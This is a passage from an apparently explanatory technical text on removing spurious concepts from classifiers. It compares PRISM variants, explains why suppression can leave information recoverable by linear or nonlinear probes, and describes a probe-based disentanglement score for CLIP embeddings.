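| PRISM, cues guessed by a language model | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, correct cues supplied | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, cues guessed by a language model | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, correct cues supplied | 76.6% | 21.0% |

Every removal did worse than no removal on both measures. Naming the correct cues helped, so bad guesses caused only part of the damage. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the rest arose because the directions for the two cues overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one then leaves part of the other, which the new classifier can rely on. Removing essential information about the class would also explain the lower overall accuracy.

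*WRING Out The Bias* (Gerych, Parent et al., 2026) likewise reports that projecting out one concept can strengthen biases that nobody was testing for. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy for every known cue, including those the method was not meant to remove.

### Whether the concept is unused or gone

Higher worst-group accuracy can show that a classifier relies less on the background, but its activations may still contain information about the background. DFR, for example, retrains only the last layer, so the layers below contain as much of this information as before. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) cites evidence that retraining the last layer on a balanced subset is enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

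If the only aim is to correct this classifier's errors, it doesn't matter that the background is still there. It does matter if someone will train another classifier on the same activations, or if the aim is to stop anyone from recovering a private attribute such as gender. An evaluator can test whether the concept is still present in four steps:

1. Record the activations with suppression switched on, both at the edited layer and at the final one.
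2. Train a new probe to predict the concept from them. The old probe may fail only because it looks along the direction that suppression removed.
3. Use equal numbers of images from all four groups. In Waterbirds' original training set, a probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy from the bird alone.
4. Test the probe on new images, and compare its accuracy with chance and with a probe trained on the unsuppressed activations.

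The evaluator should then repeat the test with a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network. Suppose that after suppression, water images have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and land images have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. A linear probe trained by logistic regression gets weights of zero and performs at chance. Multiplying the two activations gives 1 for water and −1 for land, so a nonlinear probe can classify every image correctly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so they could still use the background. If both probes perform at chance, the concept is probably gone from that layer, although a larger probe or more training images might still detect it.

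A probe can also measure how much of a concept reaches the output. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, trained a linear probe to predict a profession from CLIP's text embeddings, then a second probe to predict gender or race from the first probe's outputs. Their disentanglement score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{output}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{features}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

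where $A_{\text{features}}$ is the accuracy of predicting the attribute directly from the embeddings and $A_{\text{output}}$ is the accuracy of predicting it from the profession outputs. If gender is 98% predictable from the embeddings, 60% from the outputs and 50% by chance, $D$ is $1 - 0.10/0.48 = 0.79$.

Gender and race were almost perfectly predictable from both the original embeddings and their SAE features. But less of this information carried over into the profession predictions with SAE features, where the score was 1.7 to 2.6 times as high for gender and over 5 times as high for race.

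Guimard and colleagues used SAE features to edit the text embeddings of class names, weakening features related to the bias and strengthening those related to the class. This raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 28 points. The method did not change the image embeddings, so a probe trained on them would predict the background as accurately as before.
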